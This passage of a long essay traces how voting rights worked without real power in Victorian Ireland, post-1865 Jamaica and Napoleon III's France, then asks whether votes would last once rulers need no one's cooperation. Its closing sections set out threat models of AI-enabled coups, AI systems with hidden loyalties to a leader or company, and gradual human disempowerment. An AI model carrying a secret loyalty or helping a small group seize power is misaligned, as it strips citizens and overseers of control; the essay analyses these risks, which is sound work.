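The Act still added more voters than the government had expected. Lord Mayo, the chief secretary for Ireland, had predicted 9,313 new borough voters, but the borough electorate grew by 14,952, or nearly 50 per cent, between 1865 and 1868. More than half of the increase was in Belfast. The other Irish boroughs together grew by about 23 per cent, compared with 145 per cent in the English boroughs after 1867. Belfast's new voters soon made trouble for the local Conservative elite. Protestant workmen and Catholics combined to elect William Johnston,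 an Orangeman whom the authorities had recently imprisoned for leading a banned march.

### The coercion acts

Parliament also governed Ireland with special criminal laws, which people called coercion acts. It passed dozens of them over the century, under both parties. Four of the best known show how far they went:

| Year | Government | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | Grey, Whig | Ban meetings, impose a curfew in disturbed districts and try people there by court martial |
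| 1881 | Gladstone, Liberal | Hold people on suspicion, without charge or trial |
| 1882 | Gladstone, Liberal | Try serious crimes before three judges and no jury, search houses and arrest people out at night |
| 1887 | Salisbury, Conservative | Let magistrates try boycotting and conspiracy without a jury, and ban associations |

Grey's ministers passed the first of these coercion acts the year after their Reform Act, when Irish farmers were refusing to pay tithes to the Protestant church. They had told the Lords that reform would prevent violent disturbance in England, but they were ready to use military courts against it in Ireland.

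Parliament passed the Acts of 1881 and 1882 during the Land War, a campaign by tenant farmers for lower rents and protection from eviction. The government held 955 people under the 1881 Act, including Charles Stewart Parnell, the leader of the Irish party in the Commons. The 1882 Act followed the killing of the new chief secretary and his deputy by assassins in Phoenix Park, Dublin. Irish judges disliked the plan to replace juries with special courts, and the courts never sat.

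The Act of 1887 was milder than detention on suspicion, because it required a conviction and limited magistrates to sentences of six months' hard labour. But it had no expiry date. The Irish MPs William O'Brien and John Dillon were among those who went to prison under it. When it passed, Ireland had had the same franchise as England for nearly three years, so equal voting rights had not brought equal protection from the police and the courts.

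### What Home Rule seats could and could not do

The Home Rule party wanted an Irish parliament for Irish affairs. It won about 60 of Ireland's 103 seats in 1874, at the first general election after the Ballot Act, and took many of them from Liberals. The secret ballot made it safer for tenants to vote against their landlords. It cannot have been the only cause of the party's success, because Irish tenants had openly defied their landlords at Clare more than forty years earlier, and the Liberals had beaten landlords' candidates in 1868. Barr suggests that the humbler borough voters of 1868 also changed the kind of candidate who could win.

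The Act of 1884 gave Irish labourers and small farmers the vote on the same terms as in Britain and roughly tripled the Irish electorate. Some Conservatives had wanted to leave Ireland out, but the Commons voted them down easily. At the election of 1885 the Home Rulers won 85 seats in Ireland and one in Liverpool. They gained fewer seats than the growth of the electorate would suggest, because they had already done well under the narrow franchise. The party's greater discipline mattered more than the added seats. Many earlier Home Rulers had been landowners and former Liberals who followed Parnell loosely or not at all, while the members elected in 1885 had pledged to vote together.

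These seats did not give Irish voters control of the Irish government. The cabinet in London appointed the lord lieutenant and chief secretary, who oversaw the officials running the country from Dublin Castle. Winning 85 of Ireland's 103 seats would have made Parnell prime minister of a separate Ireland. But a cabinet needed a majority of all 670 MPs, and even a party that won every Irish seat would have had fewer than one in six of them.

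The Irish members could still bargain when the House was divided. Neither British party could easily govern without them after the 1885 election, and Gladstone, who had come to support Home Rule, introduced a bill for it in 1886. More than 90 Liberals voted against it, and it failed by 30 votes. The Commons passed a second bill in 1893, but the Lords, many of whom owned Irish land, rejected it by 419 to 41. The Lords lost their absolute veto in 1911, and a third bill became law in 1914, but Parliament suspended it because of the war.

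### Morant Bay

Jamaica was a sugar colony where most people were former slaves or their descendants. Its elected assembly dated from the seventeenth century. According to Wikipedia's *1884 Jamaican general election*, 1,798 of Jamaica's 450,000 people could vote in 1863, or one in 250. Another count, for 1864, gives 1,903 registered voters, of whom 1,457 voted. In Ireland, one person in 40 could vote after 1850.

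The rising began with a court case about a man who had settled on an abandoned plantation. After a scuffle at the courthouse in Morant Bay, magistrates issued a warrant for the arrest of 28 people in the village of Stony Gut. According to The Victorian Web, the villagers captured three policemen and made them swear to leave the white side and join theirs. On 11 October 1865, a Baptist deacon named Paul Bogle led several hundred people into Morant Bay. After the militia fired on them, they attacked it and set fire to the courthouse. The National Archives' *The Morant Bay Rebellion, October 1865* puts the dead at eighteen militiamen and at least seven rioters, though the eighteen included the chief magistrate. The rioters held the parish for perhaps two days.

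Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law in the district. He told London in a despatch, which The London Gazette printed that November, that the colony had been in "very imminent jeopardy". Troops arrived, along with Maroons, the descendants of escaped slaves, who lived in their own communities and had long helped the government put down revolts. The troops and Maroons met hardly any organised resistance.

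The Victorian Web reports that a British Royal Commission later found that the authorities had put 439 people to death under martial law, burned 1,000 dwellings and flogged at least 600 people, many of them women. The National Archives gives 469 dead, but the Commission's figure is the usual one. On either count, the authorities killed more than twenty people for every one the rioters had killed. At least ten people had died in the British strikes of 1842.

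One of the 439 was George William Gordon, a mixed-race member of the Assembly who had often attacked the governor there. Gordon had been in Kingston, where ordinary law still applied, so Eyre had him arrested and shipped to Morant Bay, where a court martial could try him. He was hanged within days.

### Why the planters gave up their Assembly

Before the year ended, the Assembly voted to abolish itself, with Eyre's encouragement. Parliament then passed an Act that let the queen set up a new government, and Jamaica became a Crown colony, governed by officials appointed from London. The planters had defended the Assembly against governors for two hundred years, so they must have had a strong reason to give it up.

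In *The English in the West Indies or the bow of Ulysses* (1888), the historian J. A. Froude wrote that the members knew they could keep the Assembly only by admitting large numbers of black voters, and preferred to surrender it. By his account, they said that only a strong government could stop Jamaica from "lapsing into the condition of Hayti", where slaves had overthrown the French and founded a black republic. Froude sympathised with the planters and is not reliable on details. He dates the admission of coloured men to the franchise to changes in 1853, but according to the African Caribbean Institute of Jamaica's *NO VOTE, NO SAY! DISENFRANCISEMENT*, brown and black men already held 36 per cent of the Assembly's seats in 1852. The Institute largely agrees with him about the motive, however. It thinks the members feared the rising black middle class and wanted Britain to protect them from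 the black majority.

Other islands give better evidence, because many of them did the same. *The Transmission of Colonial Institutions* (Dippel 2013) studies the 14 British Caribbean colonies that had elected assemblies when slavery ended. Between 1854 and 1877, 11 of them voted either to abolish their assemblies or to accept a majority of appointed members. Grenada created a new chamber in 1875 with eight elected and nine appointed members, and at its first meeting the chamber passed a bill to abolish itself.

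Dippel attributes these votes to former slaves becoming voters. Most islands gave the vote to anyone with about ten acres. Planters had kept this low threshold because it helped rural voters outvote the merchants in the towns. As long as planters owned nearly all the land, the threshold was harmless to them, and members rarely won more than ten votes. After emancipation, many freed people left the plantations and bought or occupied small plots, so the electorate could grow without any new law.

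Planters tried to stop this by evicting smallholders, taxing small plots heavily and making Crown land expensive. They had less success than white landowners in the American South after the Civil War. Over 95 per cent of the islands' people were black, so planters lacked a large population of poorer whites to terrorise black voters. London could also strike down laws that discriminated too openly.

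If fear of these voters drove the planters, colonies should have given up their assemblies when the electorate grew. Dippel finds that a 10 per cent rise in registered voters increased the chance of a colony doing so by about 5 per cent and also brought more new members into the assembly. The result holds after he allows for the example of neighbouring islands and for London's wish for tighter control after the Indian Mutiny of 1857. But he has only 11 changes to explain, and the paper is an early draft. His later paper with Jean-Paul Carvalho, published in 2016 and covering ten of the sugar colonies, supports part of the argument by linking the end of the assemblies to growing pressure on the islands' elites to answer to voters.

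The exceptions, which kept their assemblies, also fit this pattern. Barbados was so crowded that freed people could get hardly any land, and Bermuda and the Bahamas had a larger proportion of white residents.

### What the planters kept

Crown rule cost the planters less than it appeared to. A governor who quarrelled with white society faced a lonely few years, and one who joined it had a pleasant posting. In Tobago, Dippel reports, appointed legislators who disliked a proposed reform of the land tax cut the governor's salary instead. Twenty years after the changes, more than 80 per cent of appointed legislators came from families that had sat in the old assemblies. (Some of these were presumably brown families, so the figure does not prove that white planters alone held on.)

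After colonies gave up their assemblies, spending moved in the planters' favour. Dippel finds that a smaller share went to schools, sanitation and medical care, though his draft is inconsistent about whether total taxes also fell. Contemporaries had instead expected Crown rule to help the poor, and many freed people seem to have expected it too. The Crown had ended slavery against the planters' wishes, and the Colonial Office official in charge of the West Indies had said that the old assemblies were unfit to educate a newly freed people. This expectation may be why few freed people fought to save a body that they might one day have controlled.

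Jamaica's legislature regained elected members in 1884, the year of the third Reform Act. Nine sat alongside six appointed members, and 9,176 of 600,000 people, or one in 65, could vote. The governor could overrule the elected members on any matter he declared important enough, and The Gleaner (2014) describes him and his council as still holding absolute power. Adults in general got the vote only in 1944. *The Colonial Franchise, 1664-1865* credits the labour rebellion of 1938 with opening the way, after planters and merchants had resisted every earlier attempt.

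### The quarrel over Governor Eyre

News of the killings divided educated Britain during the same months as the struggle over reform. John Stuart Mill, John Bright and Charles Darwin joined the Jamaica Committee, which wanted to prosecute Eyre for Gordon's death. According to History Revealed's *Jamaica's Morant Bay Rebellion*, the committee regarded Eyre as a worse danger to the empire than the people he had punished. Thomas Carlyle, Charles Dickens and Alfred Tennyson supported Eyre, who they believed had saved the island's white population from massacre.

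The Royal Commission praised Eyre for acting quickly but found that he had kept martial law in force too long and that the punishments were excessive. The government dismissed him. Mill's committee then tried several times to prosecute him or his officers, but each time a grand jury or the magistrates refused to send the case to trial. A Jamaican whom the soldiers had flogged sued Eyre for damages in England and lost in 1870, because the Assembly had passed a law protecting Eyre from such claims shortly before it abolished itself.

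Many of Eyre's critics also wanted a wider franchise at home, and they saw the two causes as connected. Frederic Harrison, a lawyer on the committee, warned that what officials did in a colony they might do next in Ireland and eventually in England. His fear did not come true in the decades that followed. Nobody tried English reformers by court martial, and the government that Eyre's critics were fighting in 1867 gave English working men the vote that year.

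But the case does show how juries and voters restrained ministers in England. They could punish a minister who had Englishmen killed, or at least embarrass him badly. The people Eyre had punished could not vote for anyone in Britain, so they had to rely on the sympathy of strangers. That sympathy was enough to get Eyre dismissed but not convicted.

### A choice besides reform and revolution

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that cannot hold off a revolt has to extend the vote or pay the poor to stay quiet. Jamaica's planters could instead hand the government to an outside power with an army and go on living off their estates under its protection. Dippel thinks that without this option, the threat of revolt might well have forced Caribbean elites to accept a wider franchise.

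In the earlier worked example, a rich person earns 3 units a period, 2 if poor voters set the taxes, and nothing after a revolution. If outside troops make revolution hopeless and living under the outside government costs him half a unit, he keeps 2.5. He would rather keep all 3, but once he expects to lose control of the assembly and be left with 2, he is better off without an assembly.

The bargain has its own commitment problem, because the elite gives up formal power and has to trust the outsider not to change sides. In the Caribbean the risk was small, since governors depended on planters for company and cooperation. Irish landowners were less fortunate. In 1800, two years after a bloody rebellion, their own parliament in Dublin voted to abolish itself and join with Britain's. Bribes and titles helped carry the vote, as did the hope of British protection. Westminster started to dismantle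 the landowners' position in 1869, when it ended the privileges of their church. It gave tenants a right to fair rents in 1881 and gave labourers the vote in 1884.

Jamaica also shows that rulers can depend on people's labour without depending on them to enforce orders. The planters badly needed black workers, and had tried to drive them off their own plots and back to the estates, but this need did not win the workers the vote. The planters did not need local people as enforcers, because most of the soldiers they relied on had no ties to the parish they were sent to punish. Machines serving as police or soldiers would have no such ties anywhere. But British troops had to answer to a Parliament where Mill and Bright could ask questions about them, whereas planters with an army of machines would have had nobody in London to satisfy.

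### Race, religion, security and land

Race is another possible explanation for Parliament's behaviour. It is hard to imagine a British governor hanging and shooting 439 people in Kent, and the planters' talk of Haiti expressed racial fear. But race does not explain which islands kept their assemblies. Barbados also had a large black majority, and its planters kept their assembly while few black people could qualify to vote. Race shaped whom Jamaica's planters saw as enemies, but they probably acted when they did because they faced being outvoted.

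Religion explains the 1829 franchise change well, since Parliament tied the new county threshold to Catholic emancipation. It explains the 1868 franchise less well, because the £4 threshold and the rules on rates kept out poor Protestants as well as poor Catholics. A Liberal newspaper in Ulster complained that the new franchise gave too much to Orangemen.

Parliament gave Ireland the vote on equal terms in 1884, when the Land War was hardly over, the Phoenix Park murders were two years old, and Irish-American bombers were attacking London. Ministers usually gave security as their reason for restricting the vote, but if security had really been decisive, Parliament should have refused Ireland more firmly in 1884 than in 1867.

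Land explains the local elites' motives best. Irish landlords wanted rents and Jamaican planters wanted cheap labour, so both had a lot to lose from an electorate of tenants or labourers. Paine makes a similar argument about European settlers in Africa, the British Caribbean and Spanish and Portuguese America, where minorities whose income came from land tended to resist a wider vote and sometimes disbanded their own legislatures. But land alone cannot explain 1884, because Irish landlords had as much to lose then as before.

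By 1884 the landlords no longer made the decision. Jamaica's planters could close their own assembly, and nobody in Jamaica had a seat in the Parliament that took over. Ireland had 103 MPs in the House of Commons, which controlled the army, and they could help bring down a British government. Gladstone had reasons to treat Ireland equally, including a wish for one rule for the whole kingdom. He also risked little, because in a House of 670 the British parties could outvote the Irish members whenever they agreed with each other, as they largely did over the coercion act of 1882.

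## Universal male suffrage without parliamentary control in Napoleon III's France

After 1884 Irishmen could vote on the same terms as Englishmen but could not choose who governed Ireland. A generation earlier, France had gone much further in giving men the vote without control over their government. Under Napoleon III, who took full power in 1851 and lost it in 1870, nearly every Frenchman could vote, but for most of that time no election could remove a minister.

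The breadth of a franchise is the share of people who have the vote. Its power is what their votes can make rulers do. Figures for the Reform Acts measure only breadth, and France shows how little breadth can mean on its own. (France was not supreme abroad, so it is no test of what supremacy does to a democracy.)

### Ten million voters and a coup

Before 1848 Frenchmen had to pay a substantial tax to qualify for the vote, and in 1846 only 240,983 qualified. The revolution of February 1848 overthrew the monarchy, and the new republic gave the vote to all men over 21. By December the electoral register had almost ten million names, about forty times as many as in 1846. In that month's presidential election Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, won 74 per cent of the votes.

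The conservatives who controlled the National Assembly from 1849 thought far too many men could vote. On 31 May 1850 they passed a law that required voters to have lived in one place for three years, which took the vote from about 30 per cent of the electorate, or close to three million men. Karl Marx called the law "the coup d'état of the bourgeoisie". As *Marx from the Margins* (2018) recounts, it let Bonaparte pose as the only representative of the people's interests. Bonaparte also personally resented the Assembly's refusal to change the constitution, which barred him from a second term.

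On 2 December 1851 Bonaparte seized power, dissolved the Assembly and restored universal male suffrage. If the law of 1850 had removed 30 per cent of voters, restoring them enlarged the electorate by about 43 per cent, a larger increase than the lower estimates give for the Act of 1832 in England. The number of voters is therefore an unreliable measure of liberty, since it can rise in a coup.

He then asked the voters to approve what he had done in a plebiscite, a yes-or-no vote on a proposal that the ruler has written. He held two more as emperor or emperor-to-be:

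| Plebiscite | Proposal | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1851 | Keep Louis-Napoléon in power and let him write a constitution | 7,481,231 | 647,292 | 92.0% |
| November 1852 | Make him emperor, with the title hereditary | 7,824,189 | 253,145 | 96.9% |
| May 1870 | Approve the liberal reforms made since 1860 | 7,350,142 | 1,538,825 | 82.7% |

Aspects of History's *Napoleon III* says that the vote of 1851 was secret and not rigged. That is roughly right if rigging means false counting, which seems to have been rare. But a third of the country was under martial law, and most opposition newspapers had disappeared. Officials handed out printed "yes" ballots, while "no" ballots were hard to find, a serious obstacle for men who could not write their own.

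Fear does not explain the whole result, though. Bonaparte had first planned to make everyone vote by signing a public register, and the armed forces did so before he changed his mind. About 11 per cent of soldiers and 24 per cent of sailors signed against him, compared with 8 per cent of voters nationally. The novelist George Sand, a republican, wrote a few months later that there had been plenty of terror and slander but that people would have voted the same way without them.

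The figures for 1852 are harder to trust. The Paris register shrank by 24 per cent between the two votes. In Toulouse it lost about 3,800 names, and the "no" vote fell from 6,000 to 1,241. Some of the shrinkage was innocent, because officials had drawn up the 1851 lists in a hurry and had since removed the dead. Even an honest count would have settled little, because the plebiscites offered no alternative ruler and a majority of "no" votes in 1851 would not have returned the deputies to their seats.

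### Official candidates

The constitution of January 1852 kept an elected chamber, the Corps législatif, but gave it little power. Geagea (2022) lists the restrictions in *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire*. The chamber had 261 deputies, down from 705. They could not propose laws, amend them on their own authority or hold ministers to account. The government appointed the chamber's president, wrote its rules and could dissolve it. The head of state appointed the members of a second chamber, the Senate, for life.

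The franchise was generous. A man needed only six months' residence, and he could now vote in his own commune (the smallest unit of local government) instead of travelling to the main town of the canton. In *The management of elections*, Price (2009) calls each general election a "quasi-plebiscite" on the regime. Because Napoleon III claimed to rule by the popular will, he needed people both to vote and to choose his candidates.

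His government therefore named an official candidate in each constituency. Martin-Gay, in *Aux sources impériales de la démocratie libérale*, describes how officials got him elected:

1. The prefect, who ran the department (France's equivalent of a county) for the government, announced the official candidate in circulars and on tours.
2. He passed instructions down to sub-prefects, police commissioners and mayors, and priests often helped. The government appointed the mayors and could choose men whom nobody had elected to the town council.
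3. The official candidate had sole use of white posters, the colour reserved for government notices.
4. The mayor delivered voters' registration cards and could recommend the official candidate as he did so. On polling day he usually presided over the vote, and could leave the room to fetch voters and hand them the right ballot paper.
5. The voter folded his paper and gave it to the president of the polling station, who could often tell from the feel of it which candidate he had chosen. France did not introduce voting booths until 1913.

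Opposition candidates lacked most of this support. Newspapers and public meetings needed official permission, and from 1858 nobody could stand for election without swearing loyalty to the Emperor. The government also drew the constituencies, often to suit its own candidates. In 1857 the government's candidates won 89 per cent of the votes.

The Conseil d'État, a body of senior officials that advised on laws and judged complaints against the administration, heard disputes over local elections and set limits on what officials could do. It allowed prefects and mayors to campaign but annulled results when they went too far. In 1856 it threw out an election in which a mayor had numbered the ballot papers so he could tell how each man had voted. In 1859 it ruled that secrecy was a duty that a voter could not waive. But when officials had broken the rules, it usually let the result stand if the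 winner's margin was large. Martin-Gay notes that this is a poor test, because a large margin may only show that the pressure worked. Complaints about general elections went to the Corps législatif itself, where nearly every member had been an official candidate.

### What the deputies could do

Rousellier (2005), in *La légitimité du Second Empire Français dans les années 1850*, calls the regime of the 1850s "semi-liberal", disagreeing with most historians, who have treated its chamber as a puppet. Deputies could not dismiss ministers or even question them, since ministers did not attend. But the deputies elected committees that examined each bill in private and could propose amendments, which went into the bill if the Conseil d'État accepted them.

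The committees sometimes used this power successfully. In 1856 one delayed a bill to open France to more foreign goods until the government, also facing protests from manufacturers, withdrew it. In 1858, after an attempt to assassinate the Emperor, another put an expiry date on a law that let the government detain or deport its opponents. The government also withdrew a bill about abandoned children, even though it had won a key committee vote by four to three. Rousellier thinks that Napoleon III wanted laws to pass almost unanimously, as his plebiscites had, and that he feared an open quarrel more than losing a bill.

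This is good evidence that the Emperor did not dictate every law. It is weaker evidence that voters had any say, because the men doing the bargaining mostly owed their seats to prefects. (Some could have won without help. A republican deputy, Alfred Darimon, reported colleagues saying that the government had adopted them because it preferred winning with them to losing against them.)

The Emperor could also bypass the chamber. The *Senatus-consulte du 25 decembre 1852*, a Senate decree reproduced by Consulta Online, let him order public works himself and gave the tariff changes in his commercial treaties the force of law. In January 1860 he signed a trade treaty with Britain that cut French tariffs, and the deputies who had blocked freer trade four years earlier had no vote on it.

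### Opposition votes in the 1860s

From 1860 Napoleon III gradually restored some of the powers and freedoms he had taken away. The chamber regained the right to question ministers and to amend bills freely. Workers gained the right to strike in 1864. From 1868 newspapers no longer needed permission to publish, and organisers of most public meetings only had to notify the authorities. These meetings were not supposed to discuss politics, but a speaker at a meeting on a social topic could ask a political question.

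| General election | Votes for government candidates | Votes for the opposition | Opposition share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1857 | 5,471,000 | 665,000 | 10.8% |
| 1863 | 5,355,000 | 1,860,000 | 25.8% |
| 1869 | 4,455,000 | 3,543,000 | 44.3% |

Opposition votes probably help explain why the reforms continued, but they can't explain why the reforms began, since there were so few of them in 1857. After 1869, when opposition parties took about three quarters of the vote in Paris, the Emperor accepted a constitution closer to parliamentary government and a ministry under Émile Ollivier, who had entered the chamber as a republican opponent. The opposition held only about a quarter of the chamber in 1869, far less than its votes would suggest, but many deputies who had supported the government now wanted reform too.

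The plebiscite of May 1870 put the new constitution to the voters. The question was cleverly framed, because voters who wanted more liberty had to back the Emperor to get it.

### France and Britain in about 1865

| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who could vote | nearly all men over 21 | fewer than one man in five |
| How they voted | on paper, with weak secrecy | aloud |
| Opposition | newspapers and meetings needed permission | critics of the government could publish freely and usually meet freely |
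| Ministers | only the Emperor could dismiss them | they had to resign or call an election if they lost the support of the Commons |
| Money | the chamber voted the budget in large blocks, and the Emperor could change tariffs by treaty | the Commons approved taxes and spending every year |

In France's 1863 election, 1.86 million men voted against the government, almost certainly more than could vote in the whole United Kingdom. They elected 32 of the 283 deputies and could not force any minister from office. Three years later, a defeat by eleven votes in the House of Commons brought down Russell's government in Britain.

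Landlords and bribers also put pressure on voters in British elections, but they worked for both parties, so a voter pressured by one side might get protection, or a larger bribe, from the other. In France most of the pressure came from a single organisation, which also ran the election.

Napoleon III's government had to court Frenchmen with no property because they could vote, unlike most British workmen. It legalised strikes and undertook public works partly to win their support. These men could also vote against the government, which became a risk for the regime as soon as censorship eased. But in 1865 they could not help to replace it with another government, as a British shopkeeper could.

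### Sham or apprenticeship

Victor Hugo, who went into exile after the coup, thought the voting worthless. In his pamphlet *Napoléon le Petit* he wrote a mock constitution in which police and censorship replaced the press and parliamentary debate. Martin-Gay thinks Hugo's attacks shaped how the French remembered the Empire for generations.

More recent historians judge the Empire more kindly. *Bonapartism as the Progenitor of Democracy*, a chapter in a book edited by Baehr and Richter (2013), considers whether the Empire helped to create the democratic Republic that followed it, while admitting that the idea may look extravagant. Some evidence supports it. Men voted regularly for eighteen years, in local as well as general elections. Maurice Agulhon, a historian of the Second Republic whom Geagea quotes, thought that men grew used to voting by doing it in their own commune, and that this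 helped to educate them as citizens. Republicans gained practice too, as five of them, including Ollivier and Darimon, took an oath they disliked so that they could oppose the government from inside the chamber.

*True Liberal Democracy ... Belongs to Napoléon III* (Bonin 2025) traces how the phrase "liberal democracy" caught on in the 1860s among people who found the vote insufficient and wanted individual liberties as well.

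The case that voting under Napoleon III served as an apprenticeship in democracy is much stronger for the 1860s than for the 1850s. In 1857, after several years of practice, voters did almost exactly what prefects wanted. The opposition grew once its supporters could read about it and hear its speakers, so these freedoms may have taught voters more than voting did. Some of the lessons were also bad. Many French seats had no serious contest until the end of the century, long after the Emperor had gone. France might also have learned faster under the Republic he overthrew, which had held two national elections in its first year.

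The Empire's popularity also proved shallow. Four months after 7.35 million men voted "yes" in May 1870, the Prussians captured Napoleon III at Sedan, and the regime collapsed within days with hardly anyone defending it. A plebiscite majority clearly did not measure how many people would stand by the ruler. In February 1871 Bonapartists won 23 of 758 seats in a new Assembly, but that election followed a disastrous war and took place with German troops occupying much of the country, so it is weak evidence of what voters had thought the previous May.

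### Judging a dominant state by its elections

Napoleon III kept universal suffrage because it made him stronger. He came from no ancient dynasty and had won no battles, and, as Rousellier argues, huge votes gave him the authority that other monarchs got from birth or conquest. They also strengthened him against parliament, because he could claim to speak for seven million voters and a deputy for only some thousands. British politicians widened the franchise while competing for control of the Commons, whereas in France a president widened it to help him get rid of an assembly that stood in his way.

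A government with an overwhelming lead over other states could do something similar without taking the vote from anyone. Every adult might still be registered, and turnout might be high. More useful tests are whether critics can organise without the government's permission, whether ministers leave office when they lose, and whether ministers can raise and spend money that the legislature has refused them. Victorian Britain had a narrow franchise but did fairly well on these tests, at least within Britain itself, so the working men who got the vote in 1867 gained a share of real power.

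Napoleon III's methods also needed many people to carry them out, and some were reluctant. Eight prefects resigned over the coup. In 1853 the prefect of the Haute-Garonne, the department around Toulouse, counted only 53 Bonapartists among his 985 officials. When the government ordered arrests under the law of 1858, some public prosecutors obstructed them. A ruler with software that ran the registers, approved the meetings and chose which news people saw would not face this resistance, and he could leave the franchise unchanged.

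## Whether votes already won would last if rulers needed no one's cooperation

In a democracy that gains superior AI, nearly every adult will already have the vote. British reformers had to persuade or frighten Parliament into acting, because it could block them by doing nothing. Anyone who wants to abolish an existing vote has to act, and has usually needed help from many people. Keeping the vote may therefore be easier than winning it.

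### Why nobody repealed the Reform Acts

After 1832 no government tried to cut back the franchise in Great Britain as a whole. Parliament did take the vote from a few boroughs for bribery, including Sudbury in 1844 and St Albans in 1852, but these were small places that neither party needed.

The Tories had the best reason to want the 1832 Reform Act repealed. They had fought it for more than a year, and they won fewer than 200 of the 658 seats at the first election under it. But a repeal bill would have had to pass a House of Commons that the £10 householders had just helped to elect, and many MPs would soon have needed those householders' votes again.

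In December 1834 Sir Robert Peel, a leading opponent of the bill, told his constituents at Tamworth that he considered the Act "a final and irrevocable settlement of a great constitutional question". He had just become prime minister without a majority and needed moderate voters, so he may not have changed his mind. His party, the Conservatives, then worked to get its supporters onto the new registers, and in 1841 it too won a majority under the Act, which it had opposed.

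Something similar happened after the 1867 reform. Lord Salisbury had resigned from the cabinet over it, but he later spent nearly fourteen years as prime minister under an even wider franchise.

Voters can lose the vote even when they elect the parliament. In 1850 a French Assembly elected under near-universal male suffrage took the vote from about three in ten of the men who had it. The French conservatives presumably thought they could never win those men's support, while British Conservatives found that they could win elections with the new voters in the electorate.

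### What Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption leaves out

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of 2000, the vote solves the commitment problem only because nobody can withdraw it. But once the danger of revolt has passed, the elite would like to take back the vote as well as stop the payments, and nothing in the model explains why it can't. If it could, the vote would be no more believable than the promise of money. (In later work Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite stage a coup.)

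In practice, a government that wants to cancel elections needs soldiers, police, judges and officials to cooperate, and enough taxpayers to keep paying. The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much depends on them. In it, a rich person earns 3 units a period, or 2 if poor voters set the taxes. If a failed attempt to abolish the vote would leave the rich with nothing, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds, because 3 times that chance must be more than 2.

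| Situation | Rich person's income without elections | With elections | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Voters tax the rich lightly | 3 | 2.9 | 97% |
| Machines do all the work and the rich own them | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Machines do all the work and everyone owns an equal share | 1 | 1 | no chance is high enough |

British landowners after 1832 best fit the second row. The new voters did them little harm, so attacking the franchise would have been a large risk for a small gain.

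Automation only slightly lowers the chance of success that the rich need to make a coup worthwhile, from 67 to 60 per cent. It could raise their actual chance by much more, because coups fail when soldiers disobey, officials stay at home or crowds fill the streets.

### Which protections need people

Fear of resistance protects the vote only while people can resist, and party rivalry protects it only while a minister who loses has to leave office. He leaves partly because officials are in the habit of obeying the lawful government, and they obey it partly because they expect other officials to do the same. A ruler who filled those posts with machines would not depend on officials' expectations.

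Rivalry within the elite might survive without help from ordinary people. Two factions with their own automated forces could each stop the other from abolishing elections. It is less clear that they would want millions of other people to vote in them. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post about military technology, mentions a standard explanation of why democracies rarely have civil wars over who should rule, which is that a movement able to win such a war could usually win an election instead. This explanation holds only if votes are a reasonable guide to fighting strength. Once machines do the fighting, the faction that wins the vote may have fewer drones than its rival, which then has less reason to accept the result.

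### AI-enabled coups and slower ways to lose power

In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI and political power at the research organisation Forethought, described how a leader might escape these restraints. Leaders today depend on hundreds or thousands of people who can refuse an illegal order, or delay it while they question whether it is legal. Companies could build AI systems that always obey. A president who replaced much of the civil service and the army with such systems would need very few accomplices. The head of a company that controlled millions of these systems might also need very few.

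In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Davidson sets out three main dangers. An institution's AI systems could be loyal to its leader instead of to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to obey the law. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons design to help the group seize power.

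Secret loyalties in AI systems would be a new problem. Police in 1848 could hear what soldiers thought of the Chartists by standing near them, but Davidson says that people outside AI companies currently can't tell whether a company has biased its systems in its own favour. He also thinks sole access to the best systems is plausible. A company might keep them for its own research, or a government might restrict them because they are dangerous, and either way a few hundred or a few thousand people would control them.

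Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of power that could happen without a plot. Governments would automate their work because machines cost less and don't take bribes or form factions, and because rival states were doing it. Crime might fall and public services might improve. People would still vote, but with less and less influence.

In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that AI could disrupt the conditions that make cooperation necessary. They draw on John Rawls, who thought that people have a practical reason to accept fair terms when they are roughly equal in power, are vulnerable to one another and have to share moderately scarce resources. An AI system that could copy itself easily, and that needed electricity instead of food, might not have this reason, even if it was able to cooperate.

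Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether artificial persons would need humans, not whether rulers would need citizens. But a ruler with an obedient machine army would also fall outside Rawls's conditions, because he could dominate everyone else. He would still owe people fair treatment and would have lost only his selfish reason to provide it.

Votes could also lose their value without anyone withdrawing them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that if the law treated AI systems as persons, it would be hard to say how many votes a self-copying system should have. Whoever controlled the copying could create obedient voters much faster than Irish landlords once did. Nobody has to face this problem yet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system is a person, and about a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood.

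### The case that established democracies last

von Knebel separates the reasons why democracies arise from the reasons why they last, and the distinction gives some grounds for optimism. To become a democracy, a country has to get its rulers to accept the change. Once it is one, parties, courts and armies organise themselves around elections, and politicians who have built careers on winning votes have something to lose. He cites research finding that countries rarely go back when rulers and excluded groups cooperated in the change, which describes Britain reasonably well.

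Even leaders who don't care about voters might keep elections, because democracies have also tended to do well. One study finds that income per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country becomes democratic. Democracies have a good record in war, perhaps because they choose their wars more carefully, and they have been better than the Soviet Union was at noticing and correcting mistakes.

But these benefits may not outlast automation. Von Knebel thinks democracies' advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Established democracies have also been less secure recently than the term suggests. In 2023, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic, and according to another study he cites, only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start to become more autocratic.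 Wealth makes this process less likely to start but does not help to stop it.

Every democracy in these studies needed its people, and this is the bigger problem for the optimists. We can't tell from the studies whether old democracies last because of their rules and habits or because their governments went on needing workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If habit is the reason, it might protect voters for decades after governments stop needing them, but it is harder to believe that it would protect them for centuries.

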